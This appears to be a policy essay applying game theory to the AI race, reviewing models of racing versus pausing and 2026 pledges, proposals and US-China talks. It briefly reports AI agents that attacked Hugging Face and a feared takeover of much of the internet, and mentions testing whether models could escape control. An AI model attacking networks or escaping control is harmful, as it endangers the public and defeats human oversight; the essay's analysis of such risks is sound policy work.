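Even in their own example, a state that cares only about survival may race. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't at 20 per cent. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds a superintelligence. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

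Critics of a moratorium think racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against slowing down alone. But a state in an assurance game should also race if its rival does, so the argument does not establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. To show that it is one, critics would have to show that the United States should race even if China had stopped. One possible reason is that AI earns money and strengthens armies long before it becomes superintelligent.

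Roussel and colleagues calculate how costly a disaster must be for each game to arise. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still reach superintelligence first. If a state races and wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster costs both states *C*.

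The table applies their formulas to bitter enemies, who value a rival's safe victory at 0, in a race where luck plays a small part. In the last column, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of a disaster (*C*) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the follower races |
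| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Evenly matched states are in an assurance game when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. When one state is far ahead, trust doesn't decide the outcome at any value of *C*. When *C* is 2, for example, the leader's advantage is secure enough for it to pause, but the follower thinks it can win only by cutting corners and would race even if it trusted the leader completely. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore applies best to closely matched rivals.

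Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and official measures, such as the American executive order of October 2023. President Trump has since revoked that order, and polls cannot show how a government would weigh a disaster against defeat by a rival.

### When firms will hold each other back

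In these games each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh use "safety threshold" for the most advanced AI that this research can handle at a given time. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI exceeds this threshold. While either firm's AI is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

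Firms that race develop at full speed, and firms that pace stay level with the threshold. Three quantities besides the risk determine which they do:

- *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's full speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

If the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is more than (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these values, either can happen. (If the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, a weighted figure that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard takes the place of the yearly rate.)

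Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 1 and β is 0.9. Most of what a firm gains from progress then comes at its rival's expense, and a year of full-speed progress by both firms raises their profits by only about 10 per cent. The lower limit is 0.05, or about a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, and the upper limit is 0.5, or about a 39 per cent chance.

Pacing gives up half of each year's progress, which costs each firm about 5 per cent of its annual profit if both do it. When the risk is smaller than that, both firms would rather race. When it is larger, both would rather pace together, but a firm that slows down alone falls behind without making anyone safer, because its rival's AI creates the same danger. Both may therefore keep racing, as in an assurance game. When the risk is above the upper limit, a firm with a small lead does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

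In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent and the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, pacing is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit and racing only 6.7 times, so the threat is serious.

The threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. Laboratories often use a model internally before outsiders know about it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible and starts to earn money. A firm that secretly speeds up gains half a year's progress on its rival for every year of lag. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but never closes the gap. The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example.

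| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.6 months |
| 8% | 7 months |
| 10% | 12 months |

A lag does more damage when the firms compete fiercely. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, pacing at a 10 per cent risk would still hold with a lag of almost six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with evaluators who work inside the firms and track unreleased models. The evaluators would have to tell each firm at least whether its rival had kept to the pace.

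How early the firms slow down also matters, because a pause doesn't make existing models safe. If two equally advanced firms have overtaken safety research, they have to wait for it to catch up, and they face the same yearly risk while they wait. In the example with a 10 per cent risk, they will wait if the research needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up, and race otherwise.

The model is too optimistic in assuming only two firms, which can watch each other more easily than five could. But it also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, which is too pessimistic, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. With profit as their only concern, the firms in the example would race at a 3 per cent yearly risk of disaster, which few members of the public would call low. Voluntary restraint is least likely to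 work in that range, so governments have the strongest reason to step in there.

### The pledges and proposals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. A company would do this in either game if it expected its competitors to carry on, so the decision does not reveal whether Anthropic would race against companies that had stopped. It does show how weak such a pledge is when the company that made it can cancel it. A promise to pause if the others did would have been easier to keep. Katzke and Futerman point out that in an assurance game, a believable promise of this kind would also lead the other side to cooperate. To make either kind of promise binding, Anthropic would have to give someone else, such as a regulator, the power to enforce it.

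In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. By September it had 1,386 signatures. The letter is fairly good evidence of what many employees want, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. Employees do not set their companies' pace, but they could make a later agreement more binding by reporting violations or refusing to take part in them.

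In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democracies would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon supported the idea.

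Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and should not be the one to set its speed. A leading company might well support a slowdown to keep its lead. That motive is a weaker explanation for support from trailing companies, which would have more to lose if a slowdown preserved the current order. Their support is still weak evidence of their intentions, because they gave up nothing by offering it.

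Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions. The company committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with the evaluators. A company that planned to break its safety rules would be reluctant to let outsiders watch. However, Anthropic could still ask the evaluators to leave unless a law required it to keep them.

Later in September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent directors. President Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that a company breaks no law by ignoring it. Signing is weak evidence that a company intends to comply, since one that intended to ignore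 the accord could also sign it to avoid a quarrel with the president. The accord mentions possible future laws, which could make it enforceable.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This puts the company at some disadvantage, because its competitors have closed gaps within weeks, but a company that only wanted to look responsible might also accept a 14-day wait. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

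Critics attacked Anthropic from opposite directions. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to write rules to protect itself from competitors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he had complained a month earlier about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model, and he expected this to burden start-ups eventually. He was right about the threshold, which the largest data centre could pass within hours, but Congress could raise it. A rule can also reduce danger even if the company that proposed it profits from it.

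The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, took the opposite view and organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause commitments in February. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's conduct so far is consistent with either being glad to slow down alongside its competitors or wanting to win. Outsiders would learn more if the competitors agreed to a binding limit and Anthropic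 had to decide whether to accept it.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain has no laboratory competing for first place, so it gives up little by supporting restraint, and its support is almost no evidence of what Washington or Beijing would accept. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The compact would become binding only if its members turned the principles into domestic law and let others check that they had done so. The independent checks are the most useful part, since they could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

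### Enforcement by one government

A government can change its companies' payoffs by fining them for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a fine of more than 2 makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the fine has to be more than 4.

But the fine has to apply to the dangerous act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for compulsory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require developers to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, test their models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the test wasn't finished by a deadline.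 The institute concluded that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment. The test would also come too late to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one.

The US government has so far preferred to leave the matter to the companies. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks told the companies to go ahead without waiting for permission. But American competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop their products, so Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Saunders notes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted, but the bill due for a vote that week dealt with electricity costs. If the government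 sets no limit and also forbids companies to agree on one, each company can only slow down on its own.

This could change in 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law would still have to survive a presidential veto. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

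The concern that waiting would let China catch up has some basis. In October the best Chinese open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading American models in cybersecurity. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, and Chinese developers did not wait, two to four waits would erase this lead. Each wait would probably shrink the lead by less than that, because American companies could use the time for other research and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Without China's agreement, American companies could therefore still stay ahead after a short wait before one especially dangerous step, but they might not under a permanent limit on speed.

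### Enforcement between states

Nobody can fine the United States or China, so each has to enforce an agreement itself. If one broke the agreement, the other could start racing again, restrict trade or, as proposals for deterrence by sabotage suggest, attack the violator's project. Some advocates of a moratorium would even support air strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman think such measures would rarely be necessary, since no state would want to break an agreement that protected it from disaster. This follows if both states are sure they are in an assurance game, but a government that was sure of that would have little need for a treaty.

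Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the threat to start racing again would be much less reliable between states. In the model, a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead in profits, while its rival stays in business and can still respond. A state that secretly gained a decisive strategic advantage could prevent any response. The threat can deter cheating only while any lead a state could gain before being discovered is too small to be decisive. An agreement would therefore have to start early, when a few months of secret progress give less of an advantage, and each side would have to report often. Each would also need to keep enough chips and researchers ready to resume quickly, which would make the threat believable but also make the agreement easier to abandon.

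The American and Chinese governments are still far from an agreement of this kind. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which both governments promised a further exchange by or in November. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Before the summit, economic officials from the two countries had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up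 work on military crisis communications.

These commitments concern communication and do not limit what either country may build. A channel could still prevent a war. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network by accident, Washington could say it was an accident before Beijing treated it as the start of a deliberate attack. Beijing would have more reason to believe this if the United States had used the channel honestly for smaller incidents.

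The summit revealed little about whether either government would slow down if the other did. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. The country that is behind in a race benefits when the leader is cautious, so Xi's statement is not strong evidence that China would accept limits itself.

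The two countries might also disagree about who should be ahead during a slowdown. When firms pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lets the follower catch up before they continue side by side. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its lead and its restrictions on chip exports. China would then have to accept second place as well as a slower pace. It might agree if it feared a disaster enough, or if it got something in return, such as a share of the benefits or a believable promise that the United States would not use its lead against it.
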